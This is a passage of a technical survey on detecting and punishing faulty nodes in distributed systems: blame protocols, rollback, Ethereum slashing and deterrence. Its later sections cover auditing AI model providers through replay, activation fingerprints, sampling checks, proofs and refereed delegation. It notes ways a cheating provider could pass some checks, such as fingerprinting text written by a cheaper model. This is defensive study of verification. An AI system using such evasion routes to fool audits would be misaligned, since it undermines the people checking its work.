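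Within these limits, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden show how to find culprits. They start from Tendermint, a protocol similar to PBFT but with randomly chosen leaders. The nodes share everything they receive, so as long as the network is reliable, all correct nodes get each message within a short time of each other. Each node can therefore work out what the others must have known at a given moment and which votes they owed, and it blames those whose votes are missing.

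This requires longer pauses between steps. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of Tendermint's design choices, the protocol does not need them for liveness alone.

When the network is reliable, correct nodes never blame one another. If a correct leader's proposal fails, at least a third of all nodes must have withheld their votes, and every correct node blames them. A faulty leader can also stop progress on its own, so the method groups views into longer periods, almost all of which include at least one correct leader.

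Nobody knows afterwards which periods were reliable, only that most of them were. A correct node can attract blame from a majority only in unreliable periods, so anyone with majority blame in more than half the periods must be faulty. But faulty nodes could take turns at withholding votes, so that none of them reaches that level. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden therefore discard some of the unreliable periods first. With 60 nodes, of which 29 are faulty, a simplified version of their rule works like this:

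1. For each period without progress, list the nodes that a majority blames.
2. Discard any period whose list has fewer than 20 names, a third of all nodes.
3. Discard any period whose list does not share at least 10 names, a sixth of all nodes, with the lists of at least half the original periods.
4. Convict every node that is on more than half of the remaining lists.

The rule never convicts a correct node. In a reliable period, the list contains at least 20 of the 29 faulty nodes and no correct nodes. Two such lists share at least 20 + 20 − 29 = 11 nodes, so every reliable period passes both tests. Reliable periods therefore still make up more than half of the remaining periods, and a correct node can't be on any of their lists.

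The rule also always convicts at least one node. An unreliable period that passes step 3 shares at least 10 names with some reliable period, and those 10 nodes are faulty. Each remaining list therefore contains at least 20 faulty nodes if its period was reliable and at least 10 if it was not. Since most of the periods were reliable, the lists contain more than 15 faulty nodes on average. If none of the 29 faulty nodes were on more than half the lists, that average could be at most 14.5, so at least one of them must be on more than half.

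The full version can identify more faulty nodes. With 90 nodes, up to 40 of them faulty, its formula guarantees about 30 convictions if the network is almost always reliable, and about 20 if it may be unreliable a third of the time.

A conviction requires signed accusations from a majority of nodes. This is weaker evidence than a PeerReview proof, which contains the culprit's own signature and remains valid no matter how many nodes are faulty or how slow the network is. If the assumptions about the network or the number of faulty nodes are wrong, the majority may convict a correct node.

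A conviction could also take days. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden consider their network model plausible over periods of tens of hours, since longer internet outages are rare. A certificate may take up to three such periods after a transaction enters the system.

Ethereum already has a simpler response to long stalls, called an inactivity leak. It gradually reduces the deposits of validators that don't take part, until the others hold a large enough share to continue. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden call it a heuristic because it has no formal specification and its guarantees are unclear.

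### Silence toward selected peers

A faulty node can also stay silent toward a few nodes while behaving correctly toward the rest. *Vigil* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls this selective silence. If enough faulty nodes ignore the same targets, the targets receive too few votes to make progress. The method of Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden limits the damage by having other nodes forward the missing votes. But it doesn't identify the silent nodes, so they can keep trying. It also requires all nodes to forward everything, even when there is no attack.

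Cheng and colleagues prove that some selective silence must go unpunished. Consider two executions:

- Node Q is faulty and sends nothing to a set of f correct nodes. It also ignores everything they send.
- Node Q is correct, but those f nodes are faulty. They discard everything Q sends and claim that it sent nothing.

All other nodes see the same thing in both executions, because they can't observe the links between Q and its accusers. If they convict Q in the first execution, they also convict it in the second, where Q is correct. This holds even on a perfectly synchronous network. Of the four classes, the fault belongs to the ambiguous one if Q is the only suspect.

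No protocol can guarantee catching a node that is silent toward f or fewer peers, so the threshold must be at least f + 1. When f + 1 nodes complain, at least one of them is correct, and on a synchronous network its complaint must be true.

Vigil, Cheng and colleagues' protocol, can reach this bound. After each round of voting, every node publishes a signed list of the nodes whose votes it received. Each node builds a graph that links two nodes only if each confirms receiving the other's vote. To prevent false confirmations, nodes can challenge one another to produce the signed votes they claim to have. Each node then removes any node with too few links from its graph, and repeats this until every remaining node has enough. All correct nodes have links to one another, so they remain. The nodes accuse those they removed and forward missing votes only among those that remain.

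Designers can set how many peers a node may ignore before it drops out of the graph. In Cheng and colleagues' example with 31 nodes and f = 8, this tolerance is 10, so a node needs links to at least 20 of its 30 peers to stay in. A faulty node that ignores 10 peers therefore escapes accusation, but if it ignores an 11th, a majority accuses it. A tolerance of 8 would lower the threshold for accusation from 11 ignored peers to the minimum of 9, but the accusations would then be reliable only with up to 8 faulty nodes instead of 10.

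Attackers can exploit this tolerance indefinitely. In a test with these settings on a real network, eight faulty nodes that each ignored 10 peers forced the others to forward 1,040 votes in every view. When each ignored 11, the faulty nodes dropped out of every correct node's graph, so the forwarding stopped. Without an attack, no forwarding was needed, and Vigil sent about 3.2 times as much data as plain Tendermint but less than a tenth as much as a version that always forwards everything.

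Accusations from f + 1 nodes are not enough to convict a node, even though at least one of the accusers must be a correct node. A correct node can accuse an innocent one by mistake if the network loses a message. If all f faulty nodes accuse the same innocent node, one such mistake brings the total to f + 1.

Cheng and colleagues simulated 61 nodes, 20 of them faulty, on a network that lost 2% of messages. With a threshold of 21 accusers, 91.2% of correct nodes were falsely accused. Raising the threshold to more than half the nodes cut the rate to 0.002%, or two cases out of 82,000. But the majority threshold failed on worse networks, where the rate rose to 46.5% at 5% message loss and 100% at 10%.

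For this reason, Vigil combines accusations from many views before convicting a node. Like the method of Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, it requires the network to be reliable more than half the time. Cheng and colleagues tested Vigil with 46 nodes in Beijing, Shanghai and Tokyo. With up to 18 faulty nodes, it convicted no correct ones. With 20, the most that the settings allowed, it convicted one correct node under one pattern of attack and seven under another. They explain that so many correct nodes missed messages that the network was effectively less reliable than the settings assumed. Raising the tolerance or requiring accusations in a larger share of views would prevent this, but the first change lets attackers ignore more peers, and with the second, Vigil convicts fewer attackers.

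### What the protocol leaves out

The definition of a fault also limits detection. A node is faulty only if it departs from its protocol, and other nodes can judge this only from its messages. Haeberlen and colleagues point out that PeerReview can't detect an overheating processor or a broken display unless the problem affects a message.

The same applies to a node that an attacker controls but that still behaves correctly toward others. *GeoShield* treats such a node as correct, on the grounds that it does no harm to the system. This is reasonable for a control system, where harm comes from wrong or late commands. But in a system that holds private data, an attacker could copy the data to an outsider while the node keeps sending all the right messages.

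Auditing also can't establish whether inputs from outside the system are accurate. In an example from Haeberlen and colleagues, a faulty weather station reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Replaying the station's log can confirm that it processed the reading correctly, but not how strong the wind was. For that, an auditor needs another source, such as nearby stations or a satellite image. Counterstrike cheats that run outside the virtual machine can escape detection for the same reason.

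Finally, nodes can do harm without breaking any rule. Haeberlen and colleagues describe this as the difference between the letter and the spirit of the law. Their toy protocol for allocating storage does not prevent deadlock. Suppose two servers each have 10 units. One client holds 6 units on the first server and is waiting for 6 on the second, while another client holds 6 on the second and is waiting for 6 on the first. Neither client will release its units until it gets the rest, so both wait forever. An audit would find nothing wrong, because all four nodes have followed the protocol.

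Designers can fix this by changing the protocol, for example by requiring clients to request units from the servers in a fixed order. A deadlock of this kind could then occur only if a client broke the rule, and an audit would show which one did. The reference implementation has to include the rule too.

A protocol can also permit freeloading. In another of the paper's examples, the users of a shared storage system choose how much space to contribute. PeerReview can't expose users who contribute nothing if the protocol allows that, but it can expose those who refuse to store a minimum amount set by the protocol.

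## What happens once a culprit is named?

A proof of misbehaviour protects nobody until someone acts on it. The simplest response is to stop dealing with the culprit. In PeerReview, each node can do this alone, because it checks the proof itself. Replicas that vote have to agree on the new membership. If some still count the culprit as a member and others don't, they disagree about how many votes make a quorum, and two quorums may no longer overlap.

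Exclusion also shrinks the group. Four replicas can mask one Byzantine fault on a partially synchronous network, but the three that remain after an eviction can't mask any. To mask a fault again, operators have to add a new replica and copy the data to it, as ePOST made new copies of the object that three faulty nodes reported not having.

The culprit's owner may also return under a new name. An organisation that issues certificates can revoke the culprit's certificate and refuse the owner another, but open networks often have no such organisation. Free Haven's *The Difficulty of Accountability*, a draft book chapter on peer-to-peer systems, notes that if operators use pseudonyms, a bad record attaches only to the pseudonym. An operator can drop that pseudonym and create another, or run several at once.

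The chapter describes three remedies. Nodes can risk little with newcomers until they earn a reputation, although a system that is too strict will also drive out good servers after a brief outage. Nodes can pay each other in small steps, so that neither side has much to lose. Designers can also return to masking, accepting that some servers will be faulty and keeping enough copies to survive them.

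### Rolling back faulty updates

Excluding a node does not undo the changes it has made. *Eventual Fault Recovery Strategies for Byzantine Failures* (Zahdeh, 2015) extends Haeberlen and colleagues' detector with a way to undo them. In Zahdeh's system, every server stores a copy of the same variables, and clients send their updates directly to each server. A trusted sequencer fixes the order of requests by signing a timestamp for each one.

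Suppose that x is 0, and a faulty client tells one server to set x to 1 and another to set it to 2, using the same timestamp. Under masking, the servers would fail to agree on either update, and x would stay 0. Here, both servers apply the update they received, so readers get 1 or 2 depending on which server they ask. Once the servers exchange signed records, the two updates prove that the client is faulty. Each server then repairs its own copy:

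1. It loads a checkpoint, which is a saved older state, into a temporary store.
2. It replays its log into that store, up to the faulty update.
3. It replaces the live store with the temporary one.

The live store keeps answering requests in the meantime. Afterwards, x is 0 on every server.

Zahdeh chooses to discard updates made after the faulty one, even correct ones, because programs often read a value before they write, so a later update may depend on false data. But the thesis is inconsistent on this point, because its pseudocode removes only the faulty update and Zahdeh also promises that no correct update is ever erased.

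Checkpoints limit how far back a rollback can reach. Detection has no deadline, so a server can never be sure that an old entry is free of faults. Servers add entries to the checkpoint when they delete them from the log, and a rollback can't remove a fault discovered after that.

After a rollback, a client that has read x = 1 may read the older value x = 0. Zahdeh calls this a lapse, and his guarantee, lapse consistency, allows each client at most one lapse per faulty update. It does not limit how many times a client reads the wrong value before the servers detect the fault. The proof relies on each server rolling back only once per faulty update. That is enough to limit lapses for a client that always reads from the same server, but a client that alternates between a server that has rolled back and one that has not could see x go from 1 back to 0 several times.

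Zahdeh tested a simplified version on up to nine small cloud servers. Even when 90% of requests were faulty, network traffic was only about 2.8 times that of an unprotected system. But the faulty client attached invalid signatures, which every server spotted immediately, so the tests measured the overhead of rolling back but not the harm done while a fault goes undetected.

He also sketches an alternative that uses masking in the background. Clients get their answers from a fast group of servers that tolerates only crashes, while a separate group of 3f+1 servers processes the same requests with full Byzantine protection. After a fault, the fast servers copy the correct values from the second group. This adds less delay than detection but needs many more machines.

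### Merging conflicting states

Rollback discards work, but some kinds of data can be merged instead. *Accountability and Reconfiguration* (Freitas de Souza, Kuznetsov and Tucci-Piergiovanni, 2021) describes a self-healing system based on merging. It uses lattice agreement, which is weaker than consensus and does not need a limit on message delays.

A lattice is a collection of values in which any two have a smallest value that includes both, called their join. For example, the join of the sets {a} and {b} is {a, b}. In lattice agreement, clients may learn different values as long as one always includes the other. One client may learn {a} and another {a, b}, but they must not learn {a} and {b}.

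To add an item, a client proposes a set to the replicas. A replica accepts if the proposal includes everything it has accepted before, and otherwise replies with what is missing. The client learns the set once a majority has accepted it.

Suppose that there are three replicas, and R2 is faulty. One client learns {a} with signed acceptances from R1 and R2. Another learns {b} with acceptances from R2 and R3. When the clients exchange their results, they find R2's signature on both. A correct replica that had accepted {a} would have rejected {b}, so R2 is guilty. The clients then repair the system:

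1. They broadcast the proof and ignore R2 from then on.
2. They propose a new membership without R2, perhaps with R4 in its place.
3. They join the two sets into {a, b}, so neither update is lost.

The membership list is itself a lattice. It records every replica ever added or removed, and a replica is a member if it has been added but never removed. Clients can therefore merge two membership changes without a vote. Records are never deleted, so a removed replica can never return under the same identity.

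An attacker could later take over former members and use them to serve old data. To prevent this, each replica's signing key changes whenever the membership does, and correct replicas destroy the old key before they answer under the new one. An attacker who breaks in afterwards can't sign anything for the old group.

The system needs a majority of correct replicas to make progress. It also assumes that clients may crash but are never malicious, because a malicious client could propose a membership full of compromised replicas. Merging doesn't suit all data. If a and b are payments that spend the same coin, merging {a} and {b} keeps both payments, and somebody still has to bear the loss.

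Systems based on consensus can recover too. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden describe a wrapper that runs an accountable protocol until correct nodes disagree, then uses the proofs of guilt to restart it without the culprits. During the recovery, messages must arrive within a known but generous time limit.

### Confiscating deposits

Exclusion and repair leave the culprit's owner no worse off than before joining. Proof-of-stake blockchains can go further because participants must deposit some of the system's currency, called their stake, to get voting power. If a participant provably breaks certain rules, the protocol confiscates part or all of the stake, a penalty known as slashing.

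Ethereum slashes validators for equivocation, such as signing two different blocks for the same position. Under the current rule, from Ethereum's *Electra* specification, a slashed validator immediately loses 1/4096 of its balance, and the validator whose block includes the evidence receives the same amount as a reward. The protocol also forces the culprit to leave and locks its deposit for about 36 days.

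Halfway through this period, the culprit pays a second penalty, which is tiny for an isolated offence but grows with the amount of stake slashed around the same time. If B is the validator's balance, T is the total stake, and S is the stake of all validators slashed in the 18 days before and after its own slashing, then:

correlation penalty = B × min(1, 3S/T)

According to *Slashing*, in Benjamin Edgington's online guide eth2book, the aim is to punish isolated incidents lightly and a possible attack severely. The factor of 3 fits the quorum argument, since two conflicting final decisions require holders of at least a third of the stake to break the rules, and tripling a third gives a penalty of 100%.

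Figment's *Beyond the Basics* estimates that the validator loses another 0.05 ETH (Ethereum's currency) for votes it misses while its deposit is locked. A validator with 32 ETH would then lose:

| Share of stake slashed | Immediate penalty | Correlation penalty | Total, with missed votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| this validator only | 0.0078 ETH | 0.00007 ETH | about 0.06 ETH |
| 1% | 0.0078 ETH | 0.96 ETH | about 1.02 ETH |
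| one third or more | 0.0078 ETH | all that remains | 32 ETH |

EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026) reports that validators held 43.8 million ETH at the end of September 2026. If 1% of that stake misbehaved together, its owners would lose about 13,000 ETH in correlation penalties. If one third did, they would lose 14.6 million ETH, which is about 1,100 times as much for about 33 times the stake.

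### Who has lost a deposit so far?

Rated's *Slashings* page, which covers incidents up to at least March 2026, lists 573 slashed validators in 151 incidents, with at most 77 slashed at once. Operators that each run more than 5,000 validators accounted for 243 of the 573, and people who stake on their own accounted for 227.

Rated's count does not include causes, but other sources attribute almost all slashings to operator error. Consensys' *Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking* attributes all 414 slashings up to February 2024 to operational mistakes, as far as the company knows. Edgington's guide says the usual mistake is to run the same validator keys on two machines, perhaps to avoid downtime. The two machines may then sign conflicting messages. He knows of one exception, in which a validator attacked a relay, a service that passes ready-made blocks to validators.

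A large incident in September 2025 fits this pattern. Cryptonewz (2025) reports that Ethereum slashed 39 validators. Routine maintenance at a staking company, Ankr, triggered one group of slashings. The others involved validators that had moved from another provider two months earlier, and investigators suspected that a second setup was still signing with the same keys. (CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* puts the total at 40.)

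So the penalties have mostly fallen on people who made mistakes, and the most severe penalties are untested. If each of the 77 validators in the largest incident held 32 ETH, together they held less than 0.006% of today's stake. Nobody has carried out the attack that the correlation penalty is meant to deter, but this doesn't show that the penalty has prevented it.

### When can an attack be made expensive?

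A penalty should hurt the attacker but not honest participants. Bitcoin has no direct way to penalise only the attacker. Its users could respond to an attack by changing the hash function used for mining, but this would make honest miners' specialised machines as worthless as the attacker's. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) studies when targeted punishment is possible. It calls a protocol "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse" if every attack that makes correct nodes disagree costs the attacker something without also harming honest participants.

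Their answer depends on the network, on whether honest participants stay online, and on the attacker's share of the resources that give voting power:

| Message delays | Honest participants | Attacker's share | Can a protocol guarantee targeted punishment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| within a known limit | may go offline | one half or more | no |
| may exceed any limit for a while | holders of voting power always online | one third or more | no |
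| within a known limit | holders of voting power always online | less than two thirds | yes, with slashing |

Suitable protocols prevent disagreement below one half in the first case and one third in the second, so there is no attack to punish.

The first result relies on the same symmetry between two conflicting chains that Neu and colleagues used. A rule that punishes the attackers would also punish honest participants in the mirror-image case.

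The second result holds because punishment can come too late. Suppose an attacker with a third of the stake causes two honest groups to disagree while the network delays all messages between them. The groups may not discover the conflict for a very long time, and meanwhile the attacker can withdraw and sell its stake, leaving nothing to confiscate once its guilt is proved. In this setting, no protocol can guarantee that the attack is expensive at all, even a protocol that is allowed to harm honest participants too.

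For the positive result, Budish and colleagues design a protocol that uses two time limits. It normally runs at the speed of the network, in seconds or less. After an attack, it needs honest participants to communicate within a much longer limit, perhaps days or weeks, and they may use other channels to do so. Slashing then has to meet three requirements:

1. Every disagreement must produce proof against some of the culprits.
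2. Honest participants must receive the proof before the culprits can withdraw their money.
3. Honest participants must then agree on a new state in which the culprits have lost their deposits.

The second requirement is why proof-of-stake systems make participants wait before withdrawing. The third is difficult because the attack has split the ledger that records the penalty. *Too Late to Slash* (2026) notes that a validator may be slashed in one finalised history but not in another.

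### When does a penalty deter?

Someone who cares only about money will refrain from misbehaving if the expected penalty exceeds the gain:

p × L > G

A penalty deters an offence when pL > G, where p is the chance that the penalty takes effect, L is the loss if it does, and G is the gain, which the culprit is assumed to keep either way. If L is 32 ETH and p is 0.9, the penalty deters any offence worth less than 28.8 ETH. If p is only 0.1, the limit falls to 3.2 ETH. The results of Budish and colleagues are mainly about p, because even a large deposit does not deter a culprit who can withdraw it before the proof arrives.

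For equivocation on Ethereum, p seems to be high, since a single node that sees both signatures can report them. *Don't Trust, Verify* examined records from a popular Ethereum-tracking website, which suggested that more than 75% of punishable acts had gone unpunished, and found that all of these apparently unpunished acts were errors in the records. For withheld messages, p is much lower because proof is hard to get.

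Cheap identities reduce L. Suppose a storage node saves $2 by freeloading before the others expose it. If a new identity is free, exclusion costs the owner nothing, and freeloading pays every time. A non-refundable joining fee of $3 would make freeloading unprofitable if exposure is certain. If only half of freeloaders are exposed, the fee has to be more than $4.

Even Ethereum excludes only the validator's key. An owner whose validator is slashed alone gets back almost all of the 32 ETH and can use it to register a new validator. The owner loses the 0.06 ETH in penalties and about 0.08 ETH in missed rewards over 36 days, at the 2.63% annual yield that EconoTimes reports. The rule deters a lone offender only if the offense would gain less than about 0.14 ETH.

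A deposit also limits a node's loss from being caught, L, without limiting its gain from cheating, G. A node with a $10,000 deposit has a reason to steal a $1 million payment it handles, even if detection is certain. Designers can limit how much value depends on one node, but some attackers profit outside the system. Budish and colleagues mention the designers of a competing protocol and an unfriendly state, either of which might think an attack is worth losing a deposit.

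The formula doesn't fit accidental faults, because there is no gain to weigh against the penalty. *Proving and Rewarding Client Diversity to Strengthen Resilience of Blockchain Networks* (2024) gives the example of a bug in one program that leads to penalties for all its users, who make up 67% of the network. Under Ethereum's rule, each of them would lose the whole deposit, as if they had planned an attack together, and the network would lose two thirds of its validators.

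The threat can still influence earlier decisions, such as which program to run. If every program has a 1% chance per year of such a bug, an operator whose program runs on 10% of the stake can expect to lose 0.3% of the deposit per year, compared with 1% for an operator whose program runs on a third. Operators therefore have a reason to choose a less common program. But the penalty can't exceed the whole deposit, so it gives them no added incentive to move from a program with a 67% share to one with 40%.

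*EIP-7716* (dapplion, Wahrstätter and colleagues, 2024) would apply similar reasoning to validators that go offline, penalizing them more when unusually many fail at once. Ethereum has, however, reduced the penalty for isolated mistakes. Edgington considered the immediate penalty unduly harsh because it mostly hit small operators who had set up their machines wrongly. Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum* shows that the Electra upgrade cut it from 1 ETH to about 0.0078 ETH for a validator with 32 ETH.

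### Who pays when the faulty part is an AI component?

When the culprit is an AI model, a penalty works only through the people responsible for it. The operator can check the model's outputs, limit what it is allowed to do, or switch to another model, and the developer can retrain it. The model has no deposit of its own, and confiscating its operator's money does not change its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Mentioning the penalty in the model's instructions might change its output, but the wording would cause that change, not any loss.

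A model's developer and operator are often different companies, and an operator who rents a model may not be able to fix it. A fine on the operator affects the developer only if a contract passes it on or customers leave. Ethereum operators are in a similar position when they lose money because of a bug in someone else's software. On Polkadot, another proof-of-stake blockchain, penalties have affected people even further removed from the fault. Polkadot's *Offenses and Slashes* describes slashes of up to 100% that also apply to nominators, who back a validator with their own money but don't run it.

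If an operator evicts a faulty copy of a model and starts another with the same weights and instructions, the new copy has a new key but the same fault. Revocation is useful only if it covers that version of the model wherever it runs and the replacement differs in whatever caused the error.

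## Can an AI component be audited by replaying its record?

PeerReview's replay audits check ordinary programs. Suppose the node is a language model, which a company rents from a provider to answer its customers' questions. The provider could save money by secretly running a smaller model than it advertises or by secretly quantizing the model (storing its weights with fewer bits). It could also make a mistake. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that for weeks stopped its service from choosing the most likely words, so some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters.

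### What the log has to hold

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It computes a score for every token it knows, a sampling step picks one, usually with some randomness, and the chosen token becomes part of the input for the next round. To repeat this, an auditor needs:

- a hash of the weights, which identifies the exact model, and the number format the provider runs it in
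- the whole prompt, including any hidden instructions that the provider adds
- the sampling settings and the random seed
- the output of every tool the model used, such as a web search
- the software versions and the type of hardware

Customers of a closed model, whose weights are secret, have very little of what they would need to replay its record. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that they never hold the weights, the full context or the seed. Song's design also has to hide the number of layers, the provider's instructions and the model's private reasoning. PeerReview lets any node request a log, which the provider of a closed model could not allow.

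The log can contain hashes in place of the secret items, with a random value mixed into each so that nobody can confirm a guess at a short prompt. But a hash only commits the provider to the data, so someone allowed to see the data still has to do the replay. This could be an inspector whom both sides trust, or a program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that the machine's owner can't look into. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses a trusted execution environment, which requires trust in the processor's maker.

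The survey *From Models to Services* (2026) found only one method that customers can use for checking an AI service without the provider's help, a statistical comparison of the service's answers with answers from the genuine weights. With about ten answers per prompt, it detected various alterations with a median power of 77.4%, so it missed a typical alteration almost a quarter of the time. If the weights are secret, customers can only compare the service's answers with its own earlier ones.

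### Why the same input can give different outputs

PeerReview assumes that every program is deterministic, but language models often give different outputs for the same input in practice, even with randomness switched off, because of how computers round numbers.

Computers store most numbers in a model in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1000 and 4 first, it gets 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

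A server usually processes requests from many users together in a batch, whose size depends on how many people are using the service at that moment. The programs that do the arithmetic on the server's graphics processors (GPUs), called kernels, split up long sums differently depending on the batch size, to keep the whole chip busy. The same request can therefore get a different answer when traffic changes.

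Thinking Machines measured this effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model set to always pick the highest-scoring token. The responses included 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". A tiny rounding difference had reversed the order of two nearly equal scores, and the texts diverged from there.

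An honest provider could therefore fail an exact replay. The provider could also log the batch size at every step, but the auditor would still need the same kernels on the same kind of chip. In some models that route each token to one of several specialised subnetworks, the content of other users' requests can also affect the output, and the provider can hardly share that content.

### Making the model deterministic

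One way to remove the variation is to make the kernels add in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines rewrote them to do this, all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual kernels, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. The improved version therefore took 62% longer than the usual kernels, though Thinking Machines had made little effort to speed it up.

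According to *LLM-42* (2026), two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted this approach. *LLM-42* proposes an alternative with less overhead for services where only some requests need to be reproducible. The server generates tokens normally, then checks them using a fixed order of addition and goes back to redo any that differ.

With a deterministic model, a single mismatch on replay proves a fault, as in PeerReview. But the kernels from Thinking Machines guarantee identical results only on the same hardware and software version. According to the abstract of *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, outputs also vary with the number of GPUs that share a model, and these kernels do not fix that. There may also be causes that nobody has traced. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), four of 20 repeated runs of a fixed model on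 a fixed input differed from the first run, and the kernel responsible remains unidentified.

### Recomputing with a tolerance

The auditor can instead accept small differences and look for ones too large to come from rounding. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way to its output. Every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest activations of the last layer in a 258-byte fingerprint, because rounding affects large values least. The auditor runs the model on the finished text and compares its own activations with the fingerprint. This is much faster than generating the text, because the auditor can process all the tokens at once.

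Across honest runs on different GPUs and kernels, at most 28 of the 128 values differed in their exponent, the part of a floating-point number that gives its rough size. When an instruction to praise tacos was secretly added, at least 67 differed. A limit of 38 produced no false positives or false negatives in the tests. For a model with 13 billion parameters, creating the fingerprint took the provider 0.26 milliseconds per token, and checking it took 81 milliseconds. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports using TOPLOC to check text that strangers' computers generated for training a model. The strangers don't know which batches the validators will check, and they lose their reward if they fail.

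However, the fingerprint has a serious weakness. It shows only that the declared model can process the text as the provider says, not that the model wrote it. A provider could write the text with a cheaper model, or by hand, and then run it through the declared model once to get a valid fingerprint. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this, and also expect trouble with slight changes to a prompt or the weights.

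Karvonen and colleagues close the gap by checking the sampling step. Many serving programs sample by adding a random number to each token's score and picking the token with the highest total. If the auditor knows the seed, it knows the random numbers too, and can work out which token it would have picked. The measure of disagreement for each token is:

δ = (the auditor's highest total) − (the auditor's total for the provider's token)

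If the auditor and the provider picked the same token, δ is 0. Suppose the auditor's total is 14.31 for "Queens" and 14.30 for "New". If the provider wrote "New", δ is 0.01, a difference that rounding could easily cause. If the total for the provider's token were 9.30 instead, δ would be 5.01, which rounding would be unlikely to explain.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. By averaging δ over many tokens, the method could distinguish a model quantized to 4 bits from the real one almost perfectly after 300 tokens (an AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory at lower precision, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The method adds nothing to the provider's costs, because the text is the evidence.

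The results depend on how closely the auditor's hardware matches the provider's. With one of the three models, the standard version of the test could not reliably detect a slight increase in randomness when honest providers were allowed to use different GPUs. When the hardware matched, the test could reliably detect the increase after a few thousand tokens.

Such a verdict is weaker than a PeerReview proof. The researchers set the test to falsely flag 1% of honest batches, whereas PeerReview never exposes a correct node. Anyone who wants to use the result as evidence must also agree on the threshold with the provider in advance, or the provider can dispute the result. Because the method relies on averages, it is better at exposing a provider that cheats all the time than one that changed a few words in a single important answer.

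### Proofs that keep the model secret

Several designs from 2026 try to assure customers who can't inspect a model that the provider is running it as advertised. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditor sends requests that look like any other user's, then asks the provider to prove how far the model's scores were from those of the advertised full-precision model. Over many requests, these distances reveal a provider that regularly serves a lower-quality model than it advertised.

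Song and *Seal, Then Sample* both use cryptographic proofs, which can show that a computation was correct without revealing the data. These proofs take a lot of computation, so both designs prove only a random sample of the work. Even so, one inference in *Seal, Then Sample* took about 13.9 hours, mostly spent running a whole-number version of the model that the proof can handle. The customer could verify the result in 46 seconds. The provider proved five of 163 chunks, so if the choice is random, an error confined to a single chunk has a 3% chance of being in the sample.

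Song checks the floating-point computation that the server actually did, with a tolerance for each operation, instead of the whole-number version. A proof for a small model (0.6 billion parameters) took about 450 seconds on a GPU. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% requires about 6.6 times as much work for the proof. Song defends the default by arguing that real shortcuts, like substituting a cheaper model, affect nearly all of the computation. That seems reasonable for cost-cutting but not for targeted tampering.

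### Finding the step where two providers differ

A customer can also give the same job to two providers and investigate only if their results differ. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) showed how a customer with little computing power can then find out which provider is right, as long as at least one is honest. This is called refereed delegation.

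Suppose that the job has 1,048,576 steps, which is 2 to the power of 20. Each provider can produce a hash of its complete state after any step. The two agree on the starting state and disagree on the final one, so somewhere in between there must be a step that they both enter with the same state and leave with different ones. The referee, who may be the client, finds it by repeatedly asking for the hashes at the midpoint. If they match, the search moves to the later half, and otherwise to the earlier half. Here the providers part ways at step 700,000:

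| Round | Hashes compared after step | Result | Steps left to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | same | 524,288 |
| 2 | 786,432 | different | 262,144 |
| 3 | 655,360 | same | 131,072 |
| 4 | 720,896 | different | 65,536 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 699,999 | same | 1 |

The referee gets the state after step 699,999, checks it against the hash that both providers gave, and runs step 700,000. One of the providers will have the wrong result. The referee has run only one step out of a million, and if the providers signed their hashes, anyone else can repeat the check. A job twice as long would need only one more round.

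*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted this to neural networks. Its referee first finds the training step where the providers diverge, then the operation within that step, such as one matrix multiplication. It requests up to about 100 hashes at a time instead of one, because hashes are short and each extra round makes the providers redo some work. If each round divided the remaining steps into 100 parts, it would take three rounds to narrow a million steps to one. Providers can store only 20 states at each level and still rerun less than 6% of the job during a dispute.

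The search fails if honest providers get different results, so it needs determinism even more than an ordinary audit does. RepOps, a library by Arun and colleagues, fixes the order of addition across different types of GPU. It made inference take 98% longer on a model with 8 billion parameters. Since two providers do the work, total computing time is about four times that of an ordinary run, still far below the factor of 10,000 or more that they cite for cryptographic proofs. RepOps so far supports only one GPU per provider and only 32-bit numbers, which are more precise but slower than the format most services use.

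*TAO* (2025) combines the search with tolerances, so that providers can keep their usual kernels. The referee looks for an operation whose results differ by more than rounding allows. It then checks that operation against a theoretical error limit or, where the limit is too loose to be useful, lets a committee vote. The vote brings back some of the fault masking that the search was meant to avoid.

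Refereed delegation needs one honest provider, much as PeerReview needs one correct witness. If the providers all give different wrong answers, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the remaining wrong answer. If they all give the same wrong answer, there is no dispute, so the search never starts.

| Method | Measured result | Added cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic kernels (Thinking Machines) | 1,000 of 1,000 answers identical | 62% more time | auditor needs the same hardware and software |
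| TOPLOC | no errors in its tests | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, plus a fast rerun | can't tell which model wrote the text |
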